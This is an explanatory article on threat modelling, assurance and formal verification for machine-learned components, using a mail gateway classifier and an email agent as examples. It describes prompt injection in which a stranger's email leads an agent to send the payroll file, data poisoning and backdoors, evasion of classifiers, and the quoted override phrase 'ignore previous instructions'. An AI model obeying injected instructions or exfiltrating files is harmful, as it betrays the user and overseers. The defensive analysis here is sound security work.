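# Formal verification, threat models and assurance arguments for machine-learned components

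## Learned components and the meaning of integrity

A learned component is a part of a computer system whose behaviour comes from parameters that training has fitted to data, rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. Examples include spam filters, malware detectors and the language models behind chatbots. In most of them, the parameters are numbers called weights inside a neural network, a function that transforms one list of numbers into another through a series of layers. Training adjusts the weights until the network's outputs fit the training examples well enough.

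Security engineers who must vouch for systems with machine-learned components start from the tools they use for other software. Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property. Threat modelling describes who might attack a system and how. An assurance argument uses proofs, tests and other evidence to support the claim that a system is fit for its job. All three were developed for handwritten code, and a trained network breaks some of their assumptions.

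### Two example systems

Two systems serve as examples throughout. One is a malware classifier in a mail gateway, the server that an organisation's incoming mail passes through before reaching an inbox. For each attachment, ordinary code computes a list of numerical features, such as the file's size or which system functions it calls. The classifier turns these features into a score, and the gateway blocks the message if the score exceeds a threshold. A vendor trained the classifier on a large collection of files labelled malicious or harmless, and occasionally ships new weights.

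The other is a language-model agent that works for a single employee. It reads her mail, answers questions about it, drafts replies, and can attach files from her folders to outgoing messages. The model itself only produces text. When that text has the form of a request to send a file, the surrounding program sends the file. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system, a model that manages a user's apps and that nobody should be able to manipulate into sending messages or transferring money on the user's behalf.

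The classifier is much easier to reason about than the agent. It takes a fixed-length input, outputs one number, and has a narrow task. The agent takes almost any kind of text, acts over many steps, and has a broad task, roughly "help with the mail".

### Why ordinary assurance falls short

An engineer who wants to know why a hand-written filter blocks a certain attachment can find the line responsible, then ask who wrote it and what would happen without it. With the classifier, she can print every weight and follow each multiplication, but in general no single weight corresponds to a rule, and the printout won't tell her what the network will do with a file it has never processed. Automatic tools face the same gap. *When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of certification methods, explains that classical verification tools model a program as a set of states with transitions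 between them, and a network that comes entirely from data looks very different. Because a network is a mathematical function, a verifier can still prove properties of its inputs and outputs, but the proof doesn't give the reviewer readable reasons for what the network does.

Requirements are the next difficulty. Testers of conventional software compare the program with a document that states what it should do. Nobody can write a complete rule for "malicious file", which is largely why vendors train a classifier. So the vendor specifies part of the requirement, perhaps a limit on how many harmless files the gateway may block, and leaves the rest to the labelled examples. Those examples are only a sample of what the vendor wants. Some are mislabelled, and none is malware written after the collection closed. The problem is worse for the agent, because most of its training text came from people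 who had no mail assistant in mind, and a tester who sees a strange reply may have no document for deciding whether it is an error.

Change control protects ordinary software by restricting who can edit the code, reviewing the edits and signing the releases. With a learned component, anyone who can change the training data can also change the behaviour. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a catalogue for assessing AI applications, therefore treats data as a more sensitive attack vector for AI than for classic IT. Placing chosen examples in the training data to attack a model is called data poisoning. It can create a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when the attacker's trigger is present. In *AI Integrity*, a policy report on such attacks, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) argue that they are potentially harder to deal with than attacks on code. Security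 tools can flag an altered line of code, but poisoned examples may leave no obvious trace in the finished model.

### Two senses of integrity

Information security traditionally has three main aims, which engineers call the CIA triad. *An Introduction to Information Security* (Nieles, Dempsey and Pillitteri, 2017), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines them roughly as follows. Confidentiality means preserving authorised restrictions on who may see information. Availability means timely and reliable access to it. Integrity means guarding against its improper modification or destruction. In the mail gateway, a leak of customers' messages would be a failure of confidentiality, a crashed server a failure of availability, and a secretly altered classifier a failure of integrity.

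Integrity and availability overlap in learned components. *Vulnerabilities of Connectionist AI Applications* (2020) observes that the prevalent attacks on the availability of AI systems work by violating the integrity of their output on a large scale. If an attacker gets an email classifier to score every attachment as malware, the mail stops even though every machine is running normally.

Integrity also has more than one meaning. Nieles and colleagues distinguish data integrity, meaning that nobody has altered the data without authority, from system integrity, meaning that the system performs its intended function unimpaired and free from unauthorised manipulation. System integrity therefore requires both that the system works and that nobody has tampered with it, but other definitions emphasise one condition or the other. *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* equates integrity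 with intactness, the absence of unauthorised or unintended changes. *Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it as a model's ability to function according to specified norms, which is closer to correctness.

A component can produce wrong results even when nobody has tampered with it. In 1996, software on the Ariane 5 rocket converted a 64-bit velocity value into a 16-bit number that could not hold it, and the corrupted result triggered course corrections so violent that the rocket had to destroy itself. The error was in the software as its makers had built it. Bruce Schneier and Davi Ottenheimer list the loss as an integrity failure in *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier on Security, 2025), under the label "processing integrity".

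The reverse case is easy to construct but harder to document, because nobody has a reason to investigate a component that works well. Suppose an administrator replaces the gateway's weights, without permission, with a version she trained at home. Her version blocks all the malware that the old one blocked and some that it missed, and it holds up no additional harmless mail. The classifier does what it should, but it is no longer intact, because no one with authority approved those weights and whatever let her install them would let somebody else install worse ones.

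The two senses of integrity require different evidence. A checksum is a short value computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. Banerjee and Aarne recommend checksums of the weights, along with signed checkpoints, to defend against an attacker who swaps a legitimate model for a poisoned one. If the checksum matches, the owner has good reason to think that the weights in the gateway are the ones the vendor released. The match doesn't show whether those weights are any good, or whether somebody poisoned the training data before the vendor computed the checksum. *Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2024) likewise distinguishes hashing, which protects data in storage and transit, from the integrity of a model's behaviour, for which it identifies a gap that future tools could help to fill.

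A failure of integrity in one sense can also cause a failure in the other. Qi and colleagues point out that poisoned data or altered weights can make a system misbehave, and that a misbehaving system can damage data, for instance by running harmful code that a model has generated.

Attacks through the input don't fit either sense of integrity neatly. A malware author can pad a file until the classifier lets it through, and a stranger can send an agent a message with a hidden order to forward the payroll file, which the model then follows (prompt injection). Neither attack changes anything inside the component, so neither would be an integrity failure if integrity meant only intactness. Most security writers still count both. Schneier on Security's *The Age of Integrity* applies the term to any manipulation of a model's training data, input or output, and Qi and colleagues place both kinds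 of attack under system integrity. That seems the more useful choice, because the agent's owner did not approve a program that follows strangers' instructions.

### What "algorithmic integrity" means

The word *integrity* has no single official meaning. NIST's online glossary lists more than twenty definitions from different publications. Most concern unaltered data, but a few, written for positioning and timing services, concern how much a user can trust that the information is correct.

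"Algorithmic integrity" has no standard definition, and people use it and related terms to mean different things. *Audit and Assurance of AI Algorithms* (2021) uses an algorithm's integrity to cover reliability, legality, fairness and regulatory compliance. Ogu uses "Algorithmic Integrity Approach" as the name of an AI policy proposal. Lee's working paper *AI Integrity* (2026), which shares its main title with Banerjee and Aarne's report, is about reasoning. In it, a system has integrity if its hierarchy of values, standards of evidence, trusted sources and selected data stays uncorrupted and verifiable, whichever values it holds. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) divides integrity into five layers, from the model to the wider information environment. Its "control integrity" concerns whether instructions and permissions hold up under adversarial input, which matters most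 for the mail agent.

Banerjee and Aarne give the closest published definition to the one needed here. They define AI integrity as systems being "free from secret or unauthorized modifications that could compromise their outputs or behavior". The definition covers the weights, the training data and the infrastructure for training and running the model. The word "secret" means that it also covers hidden changes by people authorized to modify the system. For example, an executive who can override security controls might hide a loyalty to himself in a model that he had formal authority to modify.

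Banerjee and Aarne's definition is narrower in two respects. Their report covers only the most advanced general-purpose models, which excludes the malware classifier. Their definition also concerns only modification, so an unmodified model would satisfy it even if the model had never worked. Algorithmic integrity here means that a deployed component computes what its owners approved and that nobody has altered it without authority, through data, weights or runtime. The phrase "what its owners approved" is hard to apply to the classifier, because its owners approved a file of weights together with some expectations about how it would behave, and only the weights are written down exactly.

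### Specifications, verifiers and threat models

A specification writes down some of those expectations. It is a precise statement of a property that the component must have, including the inputs for which the property must hold. Kwiatkowska and Zhang express it as a precondition on the input and a postcondition on the output. For a network $f$,

$$\forall x.\; x \models \phi_{\mathsf{pre}} \implies f(x) \models \phi_{\mathsf{post}}$$

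Whenever an input $x$ satisfies the precondition, the network's output must satisfy the postcondition. For the mail gateway, the precondition could be that every feature matches those of a known malware sample except the file size, which may be up to twice as large. The postcondition is that the score stays above the blocking threshold. "The classifier catches malware" is not a specification, because nobody has a formal description of the inputs that are malware.

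A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute that a given network has a specified property. It may report that the property holds, report that it fails (ideally with an input that shows the failure), or stop without an answer. A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it answers every query it accepts. Soundness alone does not make a verifier useful, since a program that never gives an answer is also sound. But security engineers cannot do without soundness, because wrongly reporting a property as proved is worse than giving no answer.

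A threat model specifies what the defender wants to protect, from whom, and what the attacker knows, can do and wants. According to the OECD's summary, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a NIST taxonomy (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. For the gateway, one threat model might assume an attacker who can send any attachment and test files against his own copy of the product, but cannot reach the gateway's disk. An attacker who can also contribute samples to the vendor's training set poses a different problem. Failure rates also have to be interpreted differently when there is an attacker because, as Qi and colleagues note, a fault that would occur by accident once in a million times may be one that an attacker who controls the route can trigger every time.

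Threat models focus on trust boundaries, the places where data or control passes between parts of a system that are trusted to different degrees. The gateway has one where attachments arrive from the internet and another where the vendor's updates come in. The agent has one between a stranger's message and the employee's request, but the model receives both as text.

### The kinds of evidence

No single method addresses all of this, and much confusion comes from taking an answer to one question as an answer to another.

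| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Threat analysis | Who could attack the component, by what route, and to what end? |
| Proofs about the network | Does a stated property hold for every input that the specification covers? |
| Proofs about the surrounding software | Can the agent send a forbidden file, whatever text the model produces? |
| Statistical bounds | How often can the component fail, under stated assumptions about the inputs, and with what confidence? |
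| Impossibility theorems | Which guarantees are out of reach for any method of a given kind? |
| Provenance records | Do the weights, data and code come from where the owner thinks they do? |
| Attack experiments | Can an attacker with this knowledge and this budget break the component? |
| Incidents | What has already gone wrong in real use? |
| Practitioner studies | What do the people who build and defend these systems do in practice? |

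An assurance case combines such answers into a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim in a stated setting. It aims for what NIST's *System Assurance* entry calls "justified confidence" that the system functions as intended and is free of exploitable vulnerabilities, whether intentional or accidental. For the gateway, a proof about the classifier's weights supports such a claim only if other evidence shows that those weights are the ones in use and that the feature-extraction code produces the inputs the proof assumed.

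## How threat models for learned components differ from conventional ones

In threat modelling, people who know a system draw a diagram of it, ask what an attacker could do to each part, and record the answers and countermeasures. The quality of the result depends on who took part and which attacks they already knew about. Software teams have worked this way for more than 25 years. Practitioners disagree about how much of the method applies to learned components, and the mail agent example shows where they disagree.

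### The conventional method

Adam Shostack, a consultant who led the design of a Microsoft threat-modelling tool, organises threat modelling around four questions: what the team is working on, what can go wrong, what the team will do about it, and whether it did a good job. *Threat Modeling LLMs* (Shostack + Associates, 2026), his firm's summary of a conference talk, lists these questions.

The team usually answers the first question by drawing a data-flow diagram. The diagram shows external entities (people and systems outside the team's control), processes that handle data, stores that hold it, and arrows for the flows between them. The team then marks the trust boundaries that the flows cross.

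For the second question, many teams use STRIDE, a checklist that Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg created in 1999, according to an opinion piece in Infosecurity Magazine. The letters stand for spoofing (pretending to be someone else), tampering (altering data or code without permission), repudiation (denying an action when nobody can prove who took it), information disclosure, denial of service, and elevation of privilege (gaining rights that nobody granted). Each threat violates one security property, and *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE* (Mauri and Damiani, 2022) uses these properties to decide which threats to look for in each part of a system. A thorough team checks every element in the diagram against all six categories.

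### A threat model of the mail agent

Suppose the mail agent's language model runs on a provider's servers. The diagram then has two main external entities, the employee and everyone who can send her mail. It has two processes, the model and the agent program around it, and three stores: her mailbox, her folders and a log of the agent's actions. An incoming message goes from the internet to the mailbox and from there to the agent program. The program combines the message with the employee's request and the developer's standing instructions into a single prompt and sends it to the model. If the model's reply contains a request to send a file, the program acts on it.

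The team would mark trust boundaries in three places: where mail comes in from the internet, where prompts leave the company for the provider, and where the model's text turns into an action. STRIDE then yields threats like these:

| Category | Property violated | Example in the mail agent |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authenticity | A stranger forges the finance director's address and asks for a file |
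| Tampering | Integrity | An intruder edits the agent's standing instructions |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A file went out, and the log doesn't show whether the employee asked for it |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Private mail reaches the provider inside the prompts |
| Denial of service | Availability | A flood of very long messages uses up the budget for model calls |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A stranger who cannot open the payroll folder gets the agent to send a file from it |

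An analyst who had never read about machine learning could produce all six rows. Five of them have familiar remedies, such as sender authentication, access control and better logs. She could identify the other, elevation of privilege, because the diagram shows a stranger's text reaching a process that can open the payroll folder. But she would probably propose the usual remedy of treating the message as data and checking it before use, which doesn't work for a language model.

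Her diagram also omits the training data and the weights, because she regards the model as a finished program. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a tool for modelling threats to AI systems, advises teams to draw the collection of training data even when they use a ready-made model and a provider collected the data. The mail agent's diagram then gains a store of training data, a training process, a store of weights and, as a new external entity, everyone whose writing ended up in the training data. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, those notes are another store, and a stranger's message that gets into them can affect later work.

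The list of attackers also grows to include someone who can write to the training data, someone who can query the same model from their own account, and someone who has a copy of the weights. The team has to consider harm that the agent causes without any attacker as well.

### Training data as an entry point

Mauri and Damiani analyzed a case where a sound conventional control leaves the training data open to attack. In their method, STRIDE-AI, the analyst first lists every asset a model's developers use or produce, from raw data to the deployed model, then identifies how each could fail and maps each failure to a STRIDE category.

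One threat analysis covers a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power stations. Sensors at a station send readings to a data logger card, which signs them. The energy company's platform then labels the training data and streams it to a second platform, which trains the model. An attacker could tamper with the training data by injecting false readings or by flipping the labels on genuine ones. The signature rules out injected readings, so the analyst can delete that branch of the analysis. It doesn't protect against flipped labels, because the company's platform adds the labels after the logger has signed the data.

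The vendor of the malware classifier could make the same mistake. Even if it checks that every sample file arrives unaltered, an attacker inside the labelling service can still mark a family of malware as harmless. This weakness is easy to see in a diagram that includes the labels, but a diagram of the mail gateway alone would leave out both the labels and the people who assign them.

The company can do less about the mail agent, because it calls a model that somebody else trained on text the company cannot inspect. Callers cannot change the training data, so Shostack (2026), in *PHANTOM-B*, a white paper on threats to language models, treats poisoned data as something to consider when choosing a model. The threat still belongs in the analysis, particularly because an attacker needs roughly 250 documents across a wide range of model sizes, according to Shostack, who cites an experiment by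 Souly and colleagues.

### What ordinary queries reveal

When an ordinary program correctly handles a permitted request, it should reveal only what its designers intended. A learned component reveals more, because each answer is a sample of the function that training produced. Attackers do not need a broken access rule or a bug in the code to attack a learned component. They can train a copy of the model from enough inputs and outputs, which is called model extraction, or use the answers to recover information about the training examples, which is called model inversion. They can also keep changing an input until the output is wrong, as malware authors do when they pad a file until the classifier passes it.

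Mauri and Damiani give a definition of what it would take for a training set to stay confidential. Let $F$ be a model trained on a set $f$, and let $e$ be any entry in $f$. Replace $e$ with a random entry $r$ and train a second model, $F'$, on the result:

$$f' = (f \setminus \{e\}) \cup \{r\}$$

The training set is confidential if someone who observes $F$, which was trained with entry $e$, can infer no more about $e$ than someone who observes $F'$, which was trained without it. Some models, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers, fail this test by design because their training examples are part of the model. They label a new input by finding the most similar training example. For the mail agent, the definition matters most if the company has trained the model further on its own correspondence, because a stranger's questions might then reveal pieces of other people's mail.

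An attacker's chance of success against a learned component depends on his access to it. A malware author trying to get a message past a mail gateway's classifier has to work by trial and error if he learns only whether the message arrived. If he can see the classifier's score, he can keep each change that lowers it. If he buys a copy of the product, he can make as many attempts as he likes unobserved. If he has the weights, he can calculate which small changes to the features lower the score fastest. Researchers call access to the weights white-box access and access through queries alone black-box access.

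Conventional security partly determines which kind of access an attacker has. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) points out that a white-box attacker may first have to break into the infrastructure to learn the model's parameters. If a company runs a model that anyone can download, the attacker can get the parameters without breaking in.

Keeping the weights secret gives limited protection, because attacks often transfer between models. Two classifiers trained for the same task on similar data tend to make similar mistakes. The malware author can therefore train a stand-in, alter his file until the stand-in classifies it as harmless, and then send it to the gateway. A conventional exploit works on every copy of the same program, but rarely on a competitor's independently written one. If a threat model assumes that the attacker has no access to the classifier, it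 should also state whether he has access to a similar one.

### Instructions and data in one channel

Web developers often compare prompt injection with SQL injection, a nearly 30-year-old attack on databases. Suppose a website lets visitors search for a name and pastes whatever they type into a database command. A visitor can type a name followed by another command, and the database will run both commands. The remedy is a parameterised query, in which the program sends the database a command with a gap for the name and supplies the name separately, so the database never interprets the name as part of the command.

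In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C warns that comparing the two attacks is dangerous. Databases handle instructions and data differently, and parameterised queries enforce that difference. A language model receives instructions and data as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text) and predicts the next token, with no built-in distinction between them. In the mail agent, that sequence contains the developer's instructions, the employee's request and the stranger's message.

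Developers can put tags around the stranger's message, train the model to prioritize instructions from the right source, or run a detector for suspicious text. David C thinks some of these measures make attacks harder, but they all impose a distinction on a technology that doesn't make it. He is particularly wary of filters for known phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", since an attacker can reword the message endlessly.

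David C proposes an older category instead, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges on their behalf. Developers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable", so designers have to limit the damage and accept the remaining risk. He suggests that a system that cannot tolerate that risk may not be a good use of a language model.

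One rule he recommends, from an online exchange between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. The mail agent would lose its power to send files as soon as it read a stranger's message. This would stop the payroll theft, but it would also stop the agent from attaching a brochure to a customer reply, which is the kind of task the employee wants it to do.

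David C's argument rests on how current models work, so it doesn't rule out a future design that separates instructions from data. He writes that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. Shostack's white paper calls it "currently unsolvable". Both positions lead to the same design decisions for someone securing a mail agent now.

### Failures without a line to fix

A developer can stop an SQL injection attack by changing the faulty line of code, but prompt injection in the mail agent has no faulty line to change. The same attack message may succeed on one run and fail on the next, and a countermeasure changes how often it succeeds. Retraining the model may help, but it can also change how the model handles unrelated mail, because the same weights produce all of its output.

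In *STRIDE-AI*, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz (2026) tested a chatbot that read customers' emails. They ran 50 attack prompts three times each. The attacks' overall success rate fell from 80% to 15% after they stripped markup from the emails and enclosed the text in tags. They tested only one chatbot, in a sandbox, and their success rates for each type of attack seem to be rounded (one is 85% of thirty runs, which would be 25.5 successes).

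A successful attack may also be less serious than it sounds. In one example, the chatbot announces that an angry customer now has administrator rights and prints what looks like a user database. But the description of the chatbot mentions no tool that could grant such rights, so the announcement may have been only text. Similar output from the mail agent would become dangerous when the surrounding program acted on it.

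The team working on the agent therefore cannot mark the threat as fixed. It has to record an estimated failure rate, which applies only to attacks like those in the test. The article in Infosecurity Magazine concludes that security teams can offer only statistical assurances for AI, and that even those are very uncertain.

Agents can also do harm when nobody is attacking them. A faulty mail filter can block or deliver the wrong message, but an agent has tools, and its text determines how the surrounding program uses them. Suppose the employee writes "send Anna the figures", meaning last month's sales, and the agent mails the payroll file to a different Anna outside the company. This is information disclosure without impersonation or injection. Infosecurity Magazine reports worries about OpenClaw, an open-source agent, including that agents with excessive permissions could delete users' files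 on their own.

A conventional analysis that starts by asking who might attack the system can easily miss such cases. Shostack includes them under over-reliance on the model, and notes that a model with full administrator rights can do anything to the machine it runs on. For the payroll file, the program should refuse to send certain files, whatever text the model produces. Much the same limit helps against both a hostile message and an honest mistake.

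### Extensions of STRIDE and catalogues of attacks

Researchers have adapted STRIDE to AI in several ways. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz give each letter an AI meaning in a framework that shares its name with Mauri and Damiani's but is separate from it. Spoofing means impersonating a trusted model, tampering means poisoning data or a model, and repudiation means losing provenance. Information disclosure means model inversion, denial of service means exhausting costly computing resources, and elevation of privilege means bypassing a model's safety training. A team that used only these meanings would consider poisoned training data but could miss the forged sender and edited instructions that applying plain STRIDE to the mail agent revealed.

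*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) keeps the six original STRIDE categories and adds a seventh for attacks specific to agents. The new category covers prompt injection, poisoning of an agent's context or memory, and unsafe tool use.

Analysts disagree about which threat category prompt injection belongs in. The security company Sophos lists it under both spoofing and tampering, Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz treat it as elevation of privilege, and Bandara and colleagues put it in their new category. The disagreement matters when comparing threat models by the number of threats in each category, but less when a team only needs to notice the threat. Shostack recommends using such lists to prompt discussion, without worrying about which category a threat fits.

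Catalogues collect attacks that people have already described. One example is NIST AI 100-2, a taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues, whose current edition dates from March 2025. Slides by Vassilev list indirect prompt injection, agents and supply-chain attacks among its updates. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants the prompt in something the model will read, such as an email, instead of addressing the model directly.

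MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a knowledge base of attacks on AI systems. ATLAS groups techniques by the attacker's purpose at each stage, such as gaining some level of access to a model in the 2026.07 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026). Since autumn 2025, ATLAS has also graded the evidence behind each technique, according to MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025). A grade of "feasible" means that a technique has worked in a research or academic setting. This helps the mail agent's owners set priorities, because an attack that criminals already use is more urgent than one shown to work only in research.

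The OWASP Foundation, a software security non-profit, publishes a list of ten leading risks for applications built on language models. The list is short and easy to learn, but Shostack finds little in it that is unique. For instance, STRIDE's information disclosure category already covers the entries on disclosing sensitive information and leaking the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). In December 2025, OWASP added a separate list for agents, with entries such as goal hijacking, tool misuse and rogue agents.

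| Resource | Edition | What it adds to plain STRIDE | What the analyst still has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI | 2022 | Assets from the whole life of a model, with the ways each can fail | Map failures to threats by hand |
| von der Assen and colleagues' ThreatFinderAI | 2024 | Automatic lookup of threats for each asset in a diagram | Discard suggestions that don't apply |
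| NIST AI 100-2 | March 2025 | Common terms for attacks and attackers | Find where each attack could enter the system |
| MITRE ATLAS | 2026.07 | Techniques, case studies and grades of evidence | Choose the techniques that fit the system |
| OWASP list for language models | 2025 | A short list of common risks | Work out how each would arise |
| OWASP list for agents | December 2025 | Risks from planning, memory and tools | Work out how each would arise |

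A catalogue entry becomes useful once an analyst connects it to a path through a particular system. Nagaraja and Bahsi did this for a healthcare assistant. They combined attacks from ATLAS and the OWASP list with conventional ones and assigned them to eight boundaries in their diagram. Then they built attack–defence trees, diagrams that break an attacker's goal into steps and attach defences to them. Each path consists of a precondition $P$, which gives the attacker a foothold, followed by the active attack $V$. They write this as

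$$P \;\text{SAND}\; V$$

where SAND ("sequential and") means that both must happen, in that order. In their simplest example, the attacker first has to gain control of the prompt channel, either as a malicious user or by intercepting traffic, and then injects a prompt that leaks health records.

For the mail agent, $P$ is sending the employee an email, which anyone can do. Making this precondition harder to meet therefore helps little, and the team should concentrate on later steps, especially the one where the program sends a file. Forged senders, injected instructions and honest mistakes all pass through that step. Nagaraja and Bahsi report that the threats in their study often shared a small number of choke points. MITRE (2026) looked for such points in attacks on OpenClaw by mapping the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques.

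### Old principles, new assets

Some practitioners think the search for new methods has gone too far. In *Threat Modeling AI Systems*, Michael Novack, who teaches a course on the subject for Shostack's firm, describes one camp that sees nothing new in AI security and another that wants entirely new frameworks. He places himself between them, but holds that "the underlying principles are not new", since organisations have long had to secure data pipelines and analytical models. The hosts of the podcast The Security Table similarly argue in *Don't Bury the Model T* that people need to understand the existing method better before they replace it.

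Shostack's position is more mixed than the slogan "old principles, new assets". He writes that ordinary data-flow diagrams can represent language models without extension, and that STRIDE applies to the whole system. In its account of the conference talk, his firm complains that teams work through AI catalogues only to rediscover threats that STRIDE already covers. Dandy, in *Why threat modeling is the technique that survives AI disruption*, adds that engineers lose interest in the work after an afternoon like that.

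Shostack's *Why PHANTOM-B?* says that generative AI behaves in ways that traditional threat models weren't designed to catch. It lists eight threat-modelling prompts for use only on the parts of a system that contain a language model: prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphisation, non-explainability, training issues, over-reliance, missing security engineering and bias. Several of these are not attacks. Anthropomorphisation, for example, is the mistake of expecting the model to feel guilt or know right from wrong, which can lead a team to rely on an instruction like "never send payroll files" as if it were an access rule.

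The Infosecurity Magazine article takes the opposite view, arguing that security teams can no longer rely on methods like STRIDE because they assume deterministic software. Neither the article nor Shostack reports a trial in which similar teams analysed the same system with plain STRIDE and with an AI version. Shostack's firm also sells threat-modelling courses, which gives him a commercial reason to think the skill remains valuable.

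The solar-power case supports the traditionalists. A signature protects only what was there at signing, and security engineers knew this long before they had training labels to protect. Prompt injection fits the traditionalists' view less well. Plain STRIDE led to the right row in the mail agent's table, and the problem has long been known as the "confused deputy", but the established fix is not available. The first two of Shostack's questions therefore seem to still apply, provided that the diagram includes the training data and the weights. The larger change is in the third question, what to do about a threat once the team has found it.

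The amount of new work also depends on the team's role. Shostack + Associates' *Strategy for threat modeling AI* distinguishes between organisations that train a model, those that run a model someone else trained, and those that call one over the internet. The gateway's vendor trains its classifier and has to secure the samples, the labels and the training process. The mail agent's owners call a model, so they have to consider what each prompt discloses to the provider.

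### Coverage, completeness and likelihood

A threat model can show that a team has considered the attacks specialists already know about. Von der Assen and colleagues tested this kind of coverage with ThreatFinderAI, a tool in which users draw their system from a set of 72 symbols for AI assets. The tool then looks up matching threats in three catalogues, including ATLAS. Four experts analysed a healthcare data platform by hand and found 44 threats. Seven people with no declared knowledge of cybersecurity then analysed it with the tool. Four of the seven, including a pharmacist, found every threat the experts considered relevant.

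That is a good result for beginners, but the test was easier than it sounds. The tool's database held 96 threats, including all 44 on the experts' list, so the participants only had to recognise relevant threats. The experts had compiled their list from industry reports and academic papers, so both groups could have missed an unpublished attack without the comparison showing it. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the experts' list is complete.

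Automation doesn't remove this limit. Bandara and colleagues trained models to read system diagrams and report threats, using about 1,200 annotated examples that they generated automatically. Good performance on held-out examples of the same kind would show that the models had learned those annotations, but not that they could find threats the annotations left out.

The catalogues keep growing. ATLAS had 66 techniques in version 5.0.0, in autumn 2025, and 84 in version 5.1.0, that November, according to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a security vendor's guide. A team that had checked its mail agent against all 66 would have had 18 more to consider a few weeks later. A literature search mentioned in Vassilev's slides found more than 11,000 articles on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024. Mauri and Damiani conclude that nobody can list all the failures of a machine-learning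 system at the first attempt, because this would mean considering every possible input and output. They recommend updating the analysis continually.

Likelihood is a separate problem, because many methods rely on analysts' scores for each threat, and these can look more objective than they are. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz multiply likelihood by impact, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Prompt injection scored $4 \times 5 = 20$ (critical) before their countermeasures and $2 \times 5 = 10$ (medium) afterwards. The likelihood scores are not probabilities, and Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz acknowledge that the scores depend heavily on the analyst's judgement. Nagaraja and Bahsi use CVSS, the standard system for rating software vulnerabilities, and take their scores from comparable published vulnerabilities where they can. When an attack on a language model has no published counterpart, they have to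 state assumptions.

Von der Assen and colleagues go further and estimate losses in money. A law firm wanted to know the risk of using a language model to draft objection letters. The estimate for one scenario, losing customers after a privacy failure, was zero to five incidents in ten years, each costing 100,000 to 500,000 Swiss francs. The tool ran 100,000 simulations and returned an expected loss of 1,822,151 francs. The simulations cannot make the input estimates more accurate, and von der Assen and colleagues say they cannot prove the estimates correct because data on AI risks is lacking.

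Shostack's firm criticises guidance that tells readers to estimate how likely an attacker is to do something, when they may know no more about it than the people who wrote the guidance. A team can still rank threats by what the attacker needs and could gain. An attacker needs the employee's email address to inject instructions into the mail agent, whereas poisoning the model requires getting text into the training data and waiting for a provider to train on it. Both attacks could expose the payroll file, so the team has good reason to deal with the email first, even without a probability for either.

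## Proofs about trained networks

A proof about a trained network $f$ shows that $f(x)$ has a property $P$ for every input $x$ in a set $D$. The precondition of a specification defines $D$, for example as all versions of a malware file that are at most twice its size, and the postcondition defines $P$. Researchers most often study local robustness, where $D$ contains every input that differs from one example by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate, and $P$ requires the network to classify each of these inputs the same way as the example.

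Even with only a few dozen varying features, $D$ contains more inputs than anyone could test. A verifier therefore analyzes the whole set at once, searching for either a proof or a counterexample, which is an input in $D$ that violates $P$.

### Why the query is hard

Most verifiers handle networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$, so it is either off (its input is negative and its output is zero) or on (it passes its input through). Weighted sums are easy to analyze, but 300 ReLUs have $2^{300}$ on–off patterns, or about $10^{90}$.

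In their 2017 paper on the verifier Reluplex, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that finding a counterexample in a ReLU network is NP-complete. That means a computer can check a proposed counterexample quickly, but a fast method for finding one would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

The checking half of the proof is short because, once the on–off pattern of a counterexample is given, the network becomes a linear function and a linear program can find the input in polynomial time.

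For the other half, one shows that a ReLU network can encode 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "$a$ or not $b$ or $c$", and the task is to choose true (1) or false (0) for each variable so that every clause holds. That clause fails only when $a = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = 0$, and the unit

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(b - a - c)$$

outputs 1 in that case and 0 in the other seven. Let $y_1$ be 1 minus the sum of such units over all clauses. Then $y_1$ reaches 1 exactly when every clause holds. Since a network's inputs can also be fractions, a second output adds up $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i) - \mathrm{ReLU}(2x_i - 1)$ over all variables. Each term is zero when $x_i$ is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The formula therefore has a solution exactly when some input between 0 and 1 gives $y_1 \geq 1$ and $y_2 \leq 0$. Anyone who could always answer that query quickly could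 solve 3-SAT quickly.

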